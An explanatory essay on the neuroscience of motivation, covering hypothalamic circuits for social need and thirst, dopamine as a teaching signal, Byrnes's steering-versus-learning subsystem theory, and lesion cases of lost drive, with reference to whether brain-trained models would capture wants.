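The medial preoptic nucleus, near the thirst circuit, contains neurons that play roughly the same role in the need for company as AgRP neurons play in hunger. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) housed female mice alone for up to five days and then reunited them with a former cagemate. Mice isolated for longer spent more time interacting afterwards, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days. The effect appeared in six strains,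 though its strength varied a good deal.

The team filmed neurons in the nucleus through an implanted lens. One group was active during isolation and stopped firing as soon as a companion arrived, and another group did the reverse. Activating the isolation neurons in group-housed mice made the mice seek more contact and avoid the chamber where the stimulation happened. Activating these neurons before a reunion also increased the contact that followed, in proportion to how long the stimulation had lasted. In that respect they resemble the hunger neurons more than the thirst neurons. Activating the reunion neurons reduced contact in isolated mice, and mice preferred the place where the stimulation happened. Most reunion neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons.

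Different connections from the isolation neurons produced different parts of the isolated state. Stimulating their connections to the habenula, a region involved in disappointment and aversion, made mice avoid a place but did not change their social behaviour. Stimulating their connections to the arcuate nucleus suppressed eating without being unpleasant.

Mice sense through touch that they have company. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider still acted as if they had been alone. Isolated mice preferred a tunnel with a soft cloth lining to a bare one, and 30 trips through the cloth tunnel reduced their need for contact. The team identified only 15 isolation neurons, and the cloth inhibited more than 90% of them.

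Liu and colleagues used females because isolated males tend to fight or mate. The result may not fully apply to males, since Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025) found in *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* that the effects of isolation through the hypothalamus depend on sex and context. The International Brain Laboratory's main analyses also leave out the medial preoptic nucleus.

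### Stimulating the human hypothalamus

The human hypothalamus occupies about 4 cubic centimetres, or 0.3% of the adult brain, according to *Deep brain stimulation of the hypothalamic region*. Surgeons have implanted electrodes there since 1970, when Sano and colleagues treated 51 patients with severe aggression and reported less aggression in 95% of them. This very high rate comes from an early series of patients and concerns behaviour more than feeling.

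The most detailed report of feelings comes from one patient, who had electrodes in 170 brain regions, including the hypothalamus (Parvizi, Veit and colleagues, 2022, *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus*). Current near the ventromedial hypothalamus caused deep shame, sadness and fear. The patient felt no anger, although stimulating the same region in animals typically makes them attack. Older researchers called this response "sham rage" because they could not tell what the animal felt. Tests with fake stimulation and different strengths of current confirmed that the patient's feelings depended on the current. Single pulses to the hypothalamus also produced responses in the amygdala, hippocampus, orbitofrontal cortex and insula, so the current's effects spread quickly into regions that people do record from.

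In larger groups of patients, the effects of stimulation depend on the exact site. *Mapping autonomic, mood and cognitive effects of hypothalamic region deep brain stimulation* (Neudorfer et al., 2021) covers 58 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease who had electrodes near the fornix, a bundle of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. It reports 627 bodily and behavioural responses to the current, with different kinds of response coming from separate clusters of sites. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) collects other case reports, which describe despair, reckless generosity and déjà vu after stimulation of the hypothalamus or midbrain.

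Older animal experiments are a reason for caution. The history *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands* recounts that Jules Masserman stimulated the hypothalamus of cats in the mid-twentieth century and concluded that the resulting behaviour was mechanical. It stopped when the current did, and cats that were drinking milk kept drinking throughout. Some emotional behaviour also survived removal of the hypothalamus. But an electrode excites every cell type and passing fibre near its tip, whereas light activates only the cells that researchers have chosen. Mice that learn to press a lever for relief from stimulation are also behaving much less reflexively than Masserman's cats did. The human reports are vivid but come from few people, and none shows a patient pursuing a goal as those mice did.

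### Dopamine as a teaching signal

Drives would be of little use if an animal could not learn how to satisfy them. Much of this learning appears to depend on dopamine, whose activity resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from rewards:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and $V(s_t)$ is the total future reward that the animal predicts from its current situation $s_t$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The result, $\delta_t$, is the reward prediction error. It is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse. After each step, the prediction moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward what happened:

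$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\, \delta_t$$

Suppose a tone always comes just before a drop of water with a reward value of 1, and nothing follows the water. On the first trial the mouse predicts 0, so the error is 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the mouse predicts 0.5 on the second trial and 0.75 on the third, and after many trials the water produces almost no error. If the water then doesn't come, the error is about −1. Dopamine neurons respond in roughly this pattern.

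The equation describes how to learn from $r$ but doesn't specify where $r$ comes from. A drop of water might be worth 1 to a thirsty mouse and close to 0 to one that has just drunk enough. The experiments with AgRP neurons suggest that the hypothalamus plays a large part in setting this value, since the same food produced a bigger dopamine response when these hunger neurons were active. The response also depended on learning. When Bacharach and colleagues first gave mice chocolate-flavoured pellets, the dopamine response was modest even with AgRP neurons active, and it grew once the mice knew the food.

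Dopamine is probably not the only teaching signal. Augustine found that drinking water triggered dopamine release, but dilute fluid in the gut and activation of the neurons that quench thirst did not. Yet mice will learn to press a lever when the only reward is a pause in their thirst neurons' activity, so relief from thirst may train behaviour partly through a signal other than dopamine. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, briefly silencing hunger neurons, as the sight of food does, also helped mice learn about the setting in which it happened.

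### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has built a theory of the whole brain around this division of labour. His "learning subsystem" makes up more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the striatum. It starts life producing more or less random output and improves with experience. His "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows largely innate rules. It sets the goals, sends the rewards and runs reflexes that must work from birth. Large recording datasets therefore mostly cover the learning subsystem.

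Byrnes bases the argument for the split on what genes can specify in advance. Mice flee from a dark shape growing overhead without being taught to, and such a shape is often a diving bird. Genes can wire a detector for that shape in the superior colliculus, a visual area of the brainstem, to a circuit for running away, because they specify both ends of the connection. They could not do this with the visual cortex, because which cortical neurons come to represent birds depends on what the animal sees.

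The same reasoning makes human social motives hard to explain. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist you admire. The shame is presumably innate, but no innate circuit could contain the idea of a scientist. To explain such motives, Byrnes proposes circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which he expects to find mainly in the striatum and related areas. Each learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem.

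Laughter shows how this would work. An innate circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is basically safe, as when a parent tickles a baby. A laughter assessor receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict that trigger. Connections that improve the prediction strengthen and the others weaken, much as in the dopamine equation but with the laughter signal in place of reward. Years later, a joke activates some of the same inputs, the assessor predicts laughter, and the hypothalamus responds without any concept of a joke. Byrnes suggests that there are hundreds or thousands of assessors, including one that estimates how good or bad a thought is overall and others that predict responses such as crying or goosebumps.

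Nobody has identified a Thought Assessor in the brain, and Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details". But he gives evidence that the brain can compute rewards from learned content, which the theory requires. A young songbird memorises an adult's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the memorised version, so the reward depends on something the bird had to learn. This signal is suppressed when the bird sings to a potential mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which supply separate compartments of the fly's learning centre, the mushroom body. That arrangement would suit many specialised teaching signals, but it doesn't show that each compartment predicts an innate response.

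### Where the cell types are

If the steering subsystem holds many separate innate rules, it should need many specialised types of neuron, while a general-purpose learner could reuse a few. Chen and Macosko tested this against recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons into types by the genes each cell uses. The atlases contain thousands of types, with the greatest diversity in the hypothalamus, thalamus, midbrain, brainstem and pallidum. The cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum have far more neurons, but each largely repeats the same types across its subregions.

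Chen and Macosko describe the pattern as a power law:

$$T = c\,N^{b}$$

$T$ is the number of cell types in a region, $N$ is its number of neurons, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $b$ determines how quickly new types appear as regions get larger. A region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types if $b$ were 0.2, and ten times as many if $b$ were 1. Chen and Macosko report an exponent below 1 for the learning regions and a much higher one, above 1, for the steering regions.

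Several large atlases of the mouse brain, including one from Chen and Macosko's own laboratories, show the same pattern of cell counts, which is strong evidence that the two groups of regions are organised differently. Chen and Macosko's interpretation is not independent of Byrnes's theory, since they credit him with the idea of the subsystems and with help during the writing. Many of the specialised cells may also have nothing to do with rewards. Swallowing, for example, requires a brainstem circuit that coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing, and that circuit would need its own cell types whether or not the hypothalamus also trains the cortex.

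The diversity of drive systems suggests that reconstructing them from data will take a lot of work. A model can learn a good deal about one patch of cortex from another, because they share cell types and learning rules. Learning about thirst neurons helps much less with modeling the neurons behind the need for company or sleep.

### Innate structure in the cortex

Some researchers reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker argue that evolution equipped it with specialised modules. Others compare evolution to pretraining, the long first stage of training that gives an AI model its general abilities. If either group is right, the cortex itself could contain some innate goals, and a model trained on cortical recordings might learn them.

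Byrnes concedes that genes set the layout of the cortex and its learning rules, but denies that they fill in its content. He attributes newborns' tendency to turn toward faces to a brainstem mechanism that directs their attention, rather than to innate knowledge in the cortex. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, his January 2026 account of changes to his series on the theory, he also defends the stronger claim that every human motive, including friendship and justice, traces back to the steering subsystem. He compares the brain to MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that learns by reinforcement. If MuZero's reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never come to pursue justice. He also cites David Hume's argument that no collection of facts about how the world is can establish how it ought to be, and acknowledges that not everyone accepts it.

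The MuZero comparison works only if the cortex learns the way MuZero does, which is disputed. The rodent evidence is better support. Researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells that control parenting and social contact, as well as others that control aggression. This makes it plausible that the kinder human motives also start in the hypothalamus, though nobody has shown this for a sense of justice.

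### The amygdala, insula and orbitofrontal cortex

Stimulating regions outside the hypothalamus can also produce strong feelings. In *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation*, stimulation through seven electrode contacts in three patients produced low mood. Four of the contacts were in the hippocampus and three were in the insula, a fold of cortex that helps represent the state of the body. *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex* cites earlier work on the temporal lobe in which fear made up 84% of the emotional responses, mostly after stimulation of the amygdala and hippocampus. Yih, Beam and colleagues (2019), in *Intensity of affective experience is modulated by magnitude of intracranial electrical stimulation*, found that the strength of the current affected the intensity of feelings when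 they stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex, the cingulate cortex or the insula.

Amygdala stimulation can produce something like a want. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* describes a patient who saw an imaginary green pasture during stimulation and said "I want to go there so bad".

These regions clearly take part in emotion and in judging what things are worth. But all the patients still had a working hypothalamus and brainstem, and signals can travel in both directions, as we know from the pulses that spread from the hypothalamus to the amygdala. Reports from the amygdala and hippocampus are also more common partly because surgeons place so many epilepsy electrodes there.

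Byrnes's theory allows for learned values in these regions. He counts the amygdala as part of the learning subsystem and accepts that signals from the cortex and its neighbours feed into the brainstem's reward calculations. He has also conceded that assigning a connecting circuit to one side of the boundary is somewhat arbitrary. His claim is about where the values first came from. A model trained on neural recordings might therefore still recover what a person has learned to value, but it would be less likely to recover how those values change with the person's needs.

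### Learning inside the hypothalamus

The steering subsystem also changes with experience. Chen and Macosko point to puberty, body fat and winning fights, all of which alter hypothalamic circuits and the balance between drives. Byrnes replies that a circuit can change without being a general learner. A video game stores a player's health and inventory, which change constantly while the game's rules stay fixed. He calls the brain's equivalents "idiosyncratic mutable variables". On this view, a male mouse that becomes more aggressive after winning has updated a setting rather than learned a new goal. The reply is reasonable, but a model would still need the current settings of the animal or person it was meant to copy, which could differ between two people with the same genes.

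The effect of removing hunger neurons depends on age, which is hard to explain if drives are fixed modules. According to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, adult mice that lose their AgRP neurons stop eating and starve, even though they still have their amygdala, their cortex and everything they have learned about food. Mice that lose the same neurons just after birth go on to eat almost normally. Several of the neurons' connections form only in the first week or so of life, so other circuits may take over if the loss comes early enough.

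## What brain damage shows about knowledge without wants

Adult mice that lose their hunger neurons starve, even though their cortex and memories are intact. Some injuries and diseases also take away people's wants but leave their knowledge, while others destroy the cortex but leave the wants. These cases are the closest natural comparison for a model fitted only to cortical recordings, though the comparison is poor in some respects.

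### Animals and children without a cortex

Rats recover well from surgery that removes the whole cortex, according to the review *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007). In an ordinary cage, a casual observer would notice nothing wrong, though an experienced one could pick the rat out by its posture and movements. These rats climb, swim, groom, play, eat and defend themselves. Both sexes can mate with normal partners, although they skip some of the usual steps and perform others badly. Females that lost the cortex soon after birth can raise pups to maturity. Cats operated on in infancy have similar abilities and can learn to use a visual cue in a T-shaped maze.

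The rats lose some skilled movements and the finer details of mating and mothering. But they match intact animals on a number of learning tests, and they still do the things that hunger, sex and parental care normally motivate. Stimulation experiments are consistent with these results. Current in the midbrain, or in the part of the brain that contains the hypothalamus and thalamus, tends to produce whole, natural-looking behaviours such as exploring or feeding, while current further forward or back tends to produce only fragments of behaviour.

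The operation does not remove the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum and the globus pallidus. Some of the surviving behaviour depends on them. So the experiments show that a rat can have drives without a cortex, but not that the hypothalamus and brainstem are enough by themselves.

Adult humans do much worse. Massive damage to both sides of the cortex usually leaves them in a vegetative state, which Merker attributes partly to the disruption of brainstem circuits that normally receive cortical input. Children who lose the cortex before birth do better. In hydranencephaly, a stroke or other injury in the womb destroys most of the cerebral hemispheres and fluid fills the space, but the brainstem usually survives. Merker read more than 26,000 messages from an internet group for the parents and carers of such children, and spent a week with five of the families.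 The children, aged 10 months to 5 years, smiled, laughed, fussed and cried in response to what happened around them. They preferred familiar voices, toys and tunes. A few kicked at trinkets to make a noise or pressed a switch to start a favourite toy.

Pressing a switch to start a toy looks like pursuing a very simple goal. The children have severe motor disabilities, and many have seizures and trouble regulating their temperature, so nobody can test whether they would look for food when hungry. Merker's observations come from families who chose to share them, and he had no comparison group.

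Some cortex usually remains in these children. Merker doubts that it explains their behaviour, because they tend to hear better than they see, even though the visual cortex is more likely to survive than the auditory cortex. He also cites a girl, described by the neurologist Eduard Gamper in 1926, who smiled despite having no brain tissue above the thalamus. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* rejects Merker's larger conclusion, that the midbrain and its neighbours can support conscious feeling without a cortex. Whether the children feel anything is therefore disputed, but their preferences and simple goals are easier to establish.

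### Lateral hypothalamic lesions

In 1951 the physiologists Bal Anand and John Brobeck reported that rats stopped eating after small lesions on both sides of the lateral hypothalamus. The rats starved with food in reach, and textbooks began to call the area a feeding centre. Rats kept alive by tube feeding often recovered over the following weeks.

The original lesions damaged both the lateral hypothalamus and the dopamine fibres that pass through it from the midbrain to the striatum. In 1971 Urban Ungerstedt produced a very similar syndrome by killing those fibres with a toxin, 6-hydroxydopamine. Later experiments used toxins that killed the cells of the lateral hypothalamus but spared the passing fibres. The rats in these experiments ate less and coped badly with sudden shortages, but the effect was milder than after the original lesions.

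Rats without dopamine can still walk, chew and swallow. But they do not use these movements to get food, even when it is "literally under their noses" (Berridge and Robinson, 1998, *What is the role of dopamine in reward*).

### Mice that cannot make dopamine

When a toxin kills dopamine neurons, it is hard to tell whether the animal's deficits come from losing the dopamine or the cells. Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, avoided this problem by disabling the gene for tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme that neurons need to make dopamine. Noradrenaline cells need the same enzyme, so the team restored the gene in those cells. The mice were born in the expected numbers, and their dopamine neurons and the connections to the striatum looked normal. A few weeks after birth, the mice became inactive and stopped eating.

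An injection of L-DOPA, which the missing enzyme makes and neurons convert into dopamine, reversed this within minutes. The mice became more active and ate more than ordinary mice. With regular injections they grew almost normally. According to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, restoring striatal dopamine to about 10% of its normal level is enough for the mice to feed and survive.

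Dopamine-deficient mice still detect their need for food. *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* (2004) describes experiments with insulin, which lowers blood sugar, and a second drug that stops cells from using sugar. The drugs made ordinary mice eat. The dopamine-deficient mice adjusted their blood sugar normally but did not eat in response.

Mice without dopamine also keep some knowledge about food. They prefer sugar water to plain water, according to *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson’s Disease*. In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005) tested whether these mice could learn which arm of a T-maze held food. The mice hardly move, so the team gave some of them caffeine, which gets them moving without restoring dopamine. The mice given caffeine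 learned where the food was, and the team concluded that they lacked only the motivation to seek it.

Two other results complicate this. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* reports that restoring dopamine to only the upper part of the striatum brought back the ability to learn an action that earns a reward, so some kinds of learning do need dopamine. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* reports that 72 hours after their last L-DOPA, the mice spent a normal amount of time eating but took in less food. They also struggled with hard pellets, so the researchers gave them a gel. The mice may starve partly because they have trouble with the mechanics of eating, and the researchers concluded that they had not lost the motivation to eat.

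### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure. The neuroscientist Roy Wise had argued that animals without it stop eating because food no longer feels good. Kent Berridge believed this too until his experiments on rats changed his mind.

A hungry rat that ignores food might not enjoy it, or might enjoy it and still not go after it. Berridge and Robinson separated these possibilities by delivering tastes straight into the mouth through a tube, so that the rat didn't have to do anything to get them. Rats respond to sweetness by sticking out their tongues and licking their paws, and to bitterness by gaping. The researchers used 6-hydroxydopamine to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in the striatum, including the nucleus accumbens, and ran three tests:

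- The rats reacted normally to sugar and to bitter quinine.
- After the researchers paired a pleasant taste with illness, the rats came to react to it as unpleasant.
- Diazepam, a sedative that makes tastes more pleasant to normal rats, had its usual effect.

Berridge and Robinson call the intact part "liking" and the part the rats had lost "wanting". "Wanting" is the process that makes a reward, or a cue for it, attractive enough to pursue. They use quotation marks to show that neither word implies a conscious feeling.

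Some evidence still favours a role for dopamine in pleasure. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that drugs that block one family of dopamine receptors make rats lick sugar water in shorter bursts, just as diluting the sugar does. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, which supports Berridge's view, replies that a rat has to approach a spout and choose to lick it, so licking measures wanting as well as liking. The taste test avoids that problem but measures something fairly basic, since rats still make these faces after surgeons disconnect the brainstem from the rest of the brain. The second test is better evidence of surviving knowledge because the rats had to remember that a particular taste came before illness.

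### Patients who stop acting on their own

Damage to the basal ganglia on both sides can leave a person intelligent, mobile and almost completely passive. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described this in 1981 as a loss of psychic self-activation. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* gives one of the clearest cases, a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at 3 a.m. and enjoyed gardening and good food. Small strokes had damaged the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, on both sides. His memory was intact, his general intellect was still high, and he went on teaching a little, as a routine. But in seven years of appointments he never started a conversation. He would sit in silence until the neurologist asked something and then answer sensibly. When asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always said that he had been thinking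 of nothing.

He said of his eating, "I have no appetite, no need for eating; I only eat by principle." He still knew that people have to eat, and he acted on that knowledge without feeling hungry.

A retired police officer with similar strokes never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating. He ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. Carbon monoxide poisoning had damaged the globus pallidus of a 19-year-old woman in Corsica. Her parents left her on a bench one morning for a short rest, and she was still sitting there after sunset. Patients like her carry out instructions correctly but tend to stop when no one prompts them.

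Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man with brain tumours, one of them pressing on his basal ganglia, who dived into his pool, stopped swimming and sank. He realised that he was drowning and that a few kicks would save him, but he made no effort until he saw his daughter dive in after him. The article reports that such patients feel hunger and pain but don't act on them. That fits Mr. M better than the professor, who reported no appetite, so hunger may survive in only some of these patients. Some also repeat pointless actions, such as counting ceiling tiles or switching a light on and off.

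The case reports rely on doctors' impressions and patients' self-descriptions, but *Disconnecting force from money* describes a controlled test. Thirteen patients with this condition and thirteen with untreated Parkinson's disease squeezed a hand grip. In one task, the experimenter told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, they could win different sums of money, and squeezing harder won them more of it. Both groups followed the instructions equally well, and their skin sweated, a sign of emotion, to a similar degree in response to the money. The Parkinson's patients squeezed harder when more money was at stake, but the patients with basal ganglia damage didn't, even though they registered what the money was worth.

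*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who had strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides. His IQ was normal, but he had lost his job, had not applied for unemployment benefit, and spent his days waiting for his flatmates to come home and cook. In the main experiment, he watched a light change from red to amber to green, then looked at a target. The faster he looked after green, the more he won, but looking too early cost 10 pence. Eye movements take about 200 milliseconds to start, so to win the large rewards people have to gamble by starting before the light changes. Healthy men gambled on 42% of trials and KD on 8%, and he did not gamble more with practice.

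An hour after a single dose of L-DOPA, KD gambled on 14% of the first 100 trials and 43% of the last 100. Healthy men who repeated the task without the drug showed no such change. Ropinirole, a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors, worked better over the following weeks, and he became more sociable. A scan had shown a healthy dopamine supply, so the drugs were probably compensating for damage further along the circuit. KD is a single patient, and only the healthy volunteers had a placebo comparison.

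Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, spent three years following LD, a 26-year-old man whose brain had been short of oxygen after a heroin overdose. L-DOPA didn't help him, but his scores for lost drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75% between the second and third years. His problems with planning and memory stayed much the same, which is evidence that drive and these cognitive abilities depend on partly separate circuits. The upper parts of his basal ganglia had the worst damage, while the lower parts, which have closer links to motivation, had mostly survived.

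The striking cases are a selected sample. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, a review of earlier reports, found a loss of will in 28% of patients with caudate damage and 10% of those with damage to the putamen and globus pallidus, so most people with such lesions did not develop it.

The frontal cortex is usually affected too. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients who had lost drive and had damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, and brain scans of seven showed low activity in the prefrontal cortex. The professor did not find the first rule in 50 attempts at a card-sorting task that depends on the frontal lobes. These patients kept most of their knowledge but often had trouble using it flexibly. Damage to frontal white matter can cause the same syndrome without a basal ganglia lesion, according to *The Possible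 Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring*.

### Akinetic mutism and encephalitis lethargica

People with akinetic mutism are awake and follow movement with their eyes but barely move or speak. *Unique Presentation of Akinetic Mutism and Coexisting Thyroid Storm Relating to Stroke* (Kurukumbi, Dang and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a form that follows damage around the midbrain and thalamus from one that follows damage to the anterior cingulate cortex and nearby frontal lobe. *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* reports that the frontal lobe was the most common site of damage among eight patients who developed the condition after a stroke. Some mute patients will answer a ringing telephone, so they can still speak when a strong enough habit triggers it.

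*Reversible Akinetic Mutism after Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Haemorrhage* describes two patients who improved rapidly and whose scans showed no lasting damage to the cingulate cortex. In *Case report*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a 19-year-old who became mute and rigid after surgery to drain fluid from his brain. L-DOPA greatly improved his symptoms and raised the low metabolism in his cortex and deeper brain regions. His cortex was not working normally while he was mute, so he had not simply lost his drives while his cortex stayed healthy.

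Encephalitis lethargica, an epidemic illness whose cause is still unknown, began spreading from Europe in about 1916. It left more than a million people with severe neurological disease and killed at least half a million, according to *Encephalitis lethargica*. The first patients slept almost continuously, and staff in Vienna had to wake them to eat and drink. Parkinsonism often followed one to five years later. A doctor's notes from 1927 describe one patient lying in bed "like a pillar of salt".

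*Viruses, parkinsonism and Parkinson's disease* recounts how some of the survivors responded to L-DOPA decades later. The neurologist Oliver Sacks gave it to a group of them in New York in 1969 and wrote detailed accounts of 20. One woman who had fallen ill in 1926 could give the dates of Pearl Harbor and President Kennedy's assassination, though she said that none of it seemed real to her. She had kept learning about the world through four decades in which she did almost nothing.

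Her case is good evidence that learning can continue through long inactivity, but weaker evidence about wants. People with severe parkinsonism may want to move but be unable to. The doctors who saw these patients before L-DOPA had no reliable way to tell a lack of desire from an inability to move.

### How far a patient resembles a model

The professor learned what he knew during decades in which he got hungry, tired and ambitious. The brains recorded to train models have similar histories, so a model might inherit the results of past wants as he did. But none of these cases shows that a cortex could learn as much as his did without ever having working drives. Even the dopamine-deficient mice reach adulthood only because researchers give them L-DOPA, and they eat and explore while the drug is working.

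The patients also have much more of a drive system than a cortical model would. Their hypothalamus and brainstem are mostly intact and still regulate their breathing, hormones and sleep. The link between valuing something and acting to get it fails. The basal ganglia lesions are not clearly outside the brain's learning regions either, since Steven Byrnes's theory counts most of the striatum as part of the learning subsystem. The professor's case is therefore a poor test of what happens when only the innate, goal-setting circuits are missing.

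A model might, however, reproduce patterns of motivated activity that the professor's brain no longer produced. The model's training data come from animals and people whose drives were working during recording, whereas the cortex of a patient with lost drive is often underactive.

These patients could act when someone else asked them to, and a model trained on neural recordings also produces output when someone gives it an input. But the patients' answers came from a whole brain that could understand the request and control a body, so they don't show how much of that a model would reproduce. A system that lacked drive would not necessarily be passive either, since some of the patients counted tiles and flicked switches.

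Damage to the frontal cortex can remove a person's drive even when the hypothalamus is intact, so the cortex does more than store knowledge. A rat whose cortex has been removed can still feed itself and raise young, but adult humans seem to need both the deep circuits and the frontal cortex to turn a need into action. A model trained on frontal recordings could capture part of that process, so it matters which cortical areas are recorded even if the model has no hypothalamus.

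## Traces of hunger and thirst across the rest of the brain

The neurons that produce thirst occupy a thin strip of the hypothalamus, but they affect most of the regions that researchers record. A model trained on those regions could therefore learn something about thirst without data from the strip itself. How much it learns depends on how clearly the other regions reflect the animal's need for water, and on whether they still do so when the activity of the thirst neurons doesn't match that need.

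### Mice that drank until they were full

The Stanford group that switched on thirst neurons with light in 2017 later recorded from the rest of the brain. *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics* (Allen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes 21 mice that began each session thirsty and drank until they lost interest in water. Each mouse sat with its head fixed in front of a spout. Licking after one odour brought water, and licking after another brought nothing. The mice licked after almost every water odour for about 226 trials, then stopped. The team presented the odours for about 78 more trials to compare responses to the same smell when the mice were thirsty and when they were sated.

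Each session used a single Neuropixels probe in a new position. Over 87 sessions the team recorded 23,881 neurons from 34 regions, including much of the cortex, the striatum, the thalamus, the midbrain and parts of the hypothalamus.

In thirsty mice, the water odour set off activity in the olfactory areas within about 150 milliseconds, and the activity spread to every recorded region by about 300 milliseconds. The first lick came at around 860 milliseconds, so licking can't explain the spread. During the task, 54% of all the recorded neurons changed their firing. In full mice, the same odour produced a weaker, brief response in many regions. The olfactory areas still distinguished the two odours well, but in 18 of 29 regions a decoder (a statistical model that predicts a condition from neural activity) did significantly worse than in thirsty mice.

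In the second before each trial, before any odour arrived, the firing of 8,395 neurons, or 35%, also correlated with whether the mouse was thirsty or full. As the mice became full, 3,811 of these neurons fired more and 4,584 fired less. These increases and decreases nearly balance, so fMRI would miss much of the change, although several regions did shift overall.

To summarise thousands of neurons at once, the team computed a weighted sum of their firing rates:

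$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the firing rate of neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. The team chose the weights that best separated thirsty trials from full ones in the period before the odour. Suppose one neuron fires 10 spikes per second in a thirsty mouse and 6 in a full one, and another fires 3 and 7. With weights of 1 and −1, the score is 10 − 3 = 7 for the thirsty mouse and 6 − 7 = −1 for the full one.

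The real score stayed high throughout each trial while the mice were thirsty. It was slightly lower by the middle of the session, fell about halfway to its final level as the mice slowed their licking, and dropped the rest of the way when they stopped. This pattern accounted for about 20% of the variation in trial-averaged activity and was nearly independent of the patterns that tracked the odour and the licking. Allen and colleagues found a version of it in almost every region, and they could distinguish thirsty from sated mice well above chance using as few as 20 neurons from one recording.

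To test whether the thirst neurons cause the pattern, the team let seven mice drink their fill, then used light to activate excitatory neurons in the subfornical organ, one of the places where thirst begins. The mice resumed the task, licking after 94% of water odours, compared with 97% when naturally thirsty, and stopped again when the light went off. The brain-wide response to the odour also returned. Among neurons whose baseline firing had fallen as the mice filled up, 67% (1,195 of 1,781) fired more during the stimulation. Among those whose firing had risen, 71% (1,003 of 1,417) fired less. Random drift would reverse about half of each group. The overall score returned to its level from the last trials before the mice were full, which was still short of its level at the start of the session.

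### When hunger and thirst compete

Allen's mice had one need and one way to meet it. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea and colleagues, 2023) studied mice that were both hungry and thirsty. They had a water spout on one side and a spout of salty liquid food on the other, equally easy to reach. After the "go" odour, each mouse got the reward on the side it licked toward first.

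The mice chose the same reward many times in a row and then switched abruptly, rather than satisfying one need completely before turning to the other or alternating to keep the two in balance. Even when hunger and thirst were about equal, they repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. Across all sessions, the runs fit a process with a 6% chance of ending at each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices. The previous choice predicted the next one much better than the current levels of hunger and thirst did.

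In seven mice, the team recorded from the frontal cortex, striatum, thalamus, hypothalamus and midbrain with four Neuropixels probes at once. About 20% of the neurons carried information about the next choice in the second before the odour, when the mouse could not know which odour was coming. This information was strongest in the midbrain and hypothalamus and weaker in the cortex, though layer 5 of the lateral orbitofrontal cortex had a significant amount. In hippocampal area CA1 and the deep secondary motor cortex, the team could not distinguish it from chance.

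Richman and colleagues call this a goal state. It seems to reflect more than the taste of the last reward, because it predicted the next choice just as well after a trial without a reward. It also became less predictive right before a switch, when a simple memory of the last reward should have stayed the same. The mice's small movements also predicted the choice, but less well than the neurons did.

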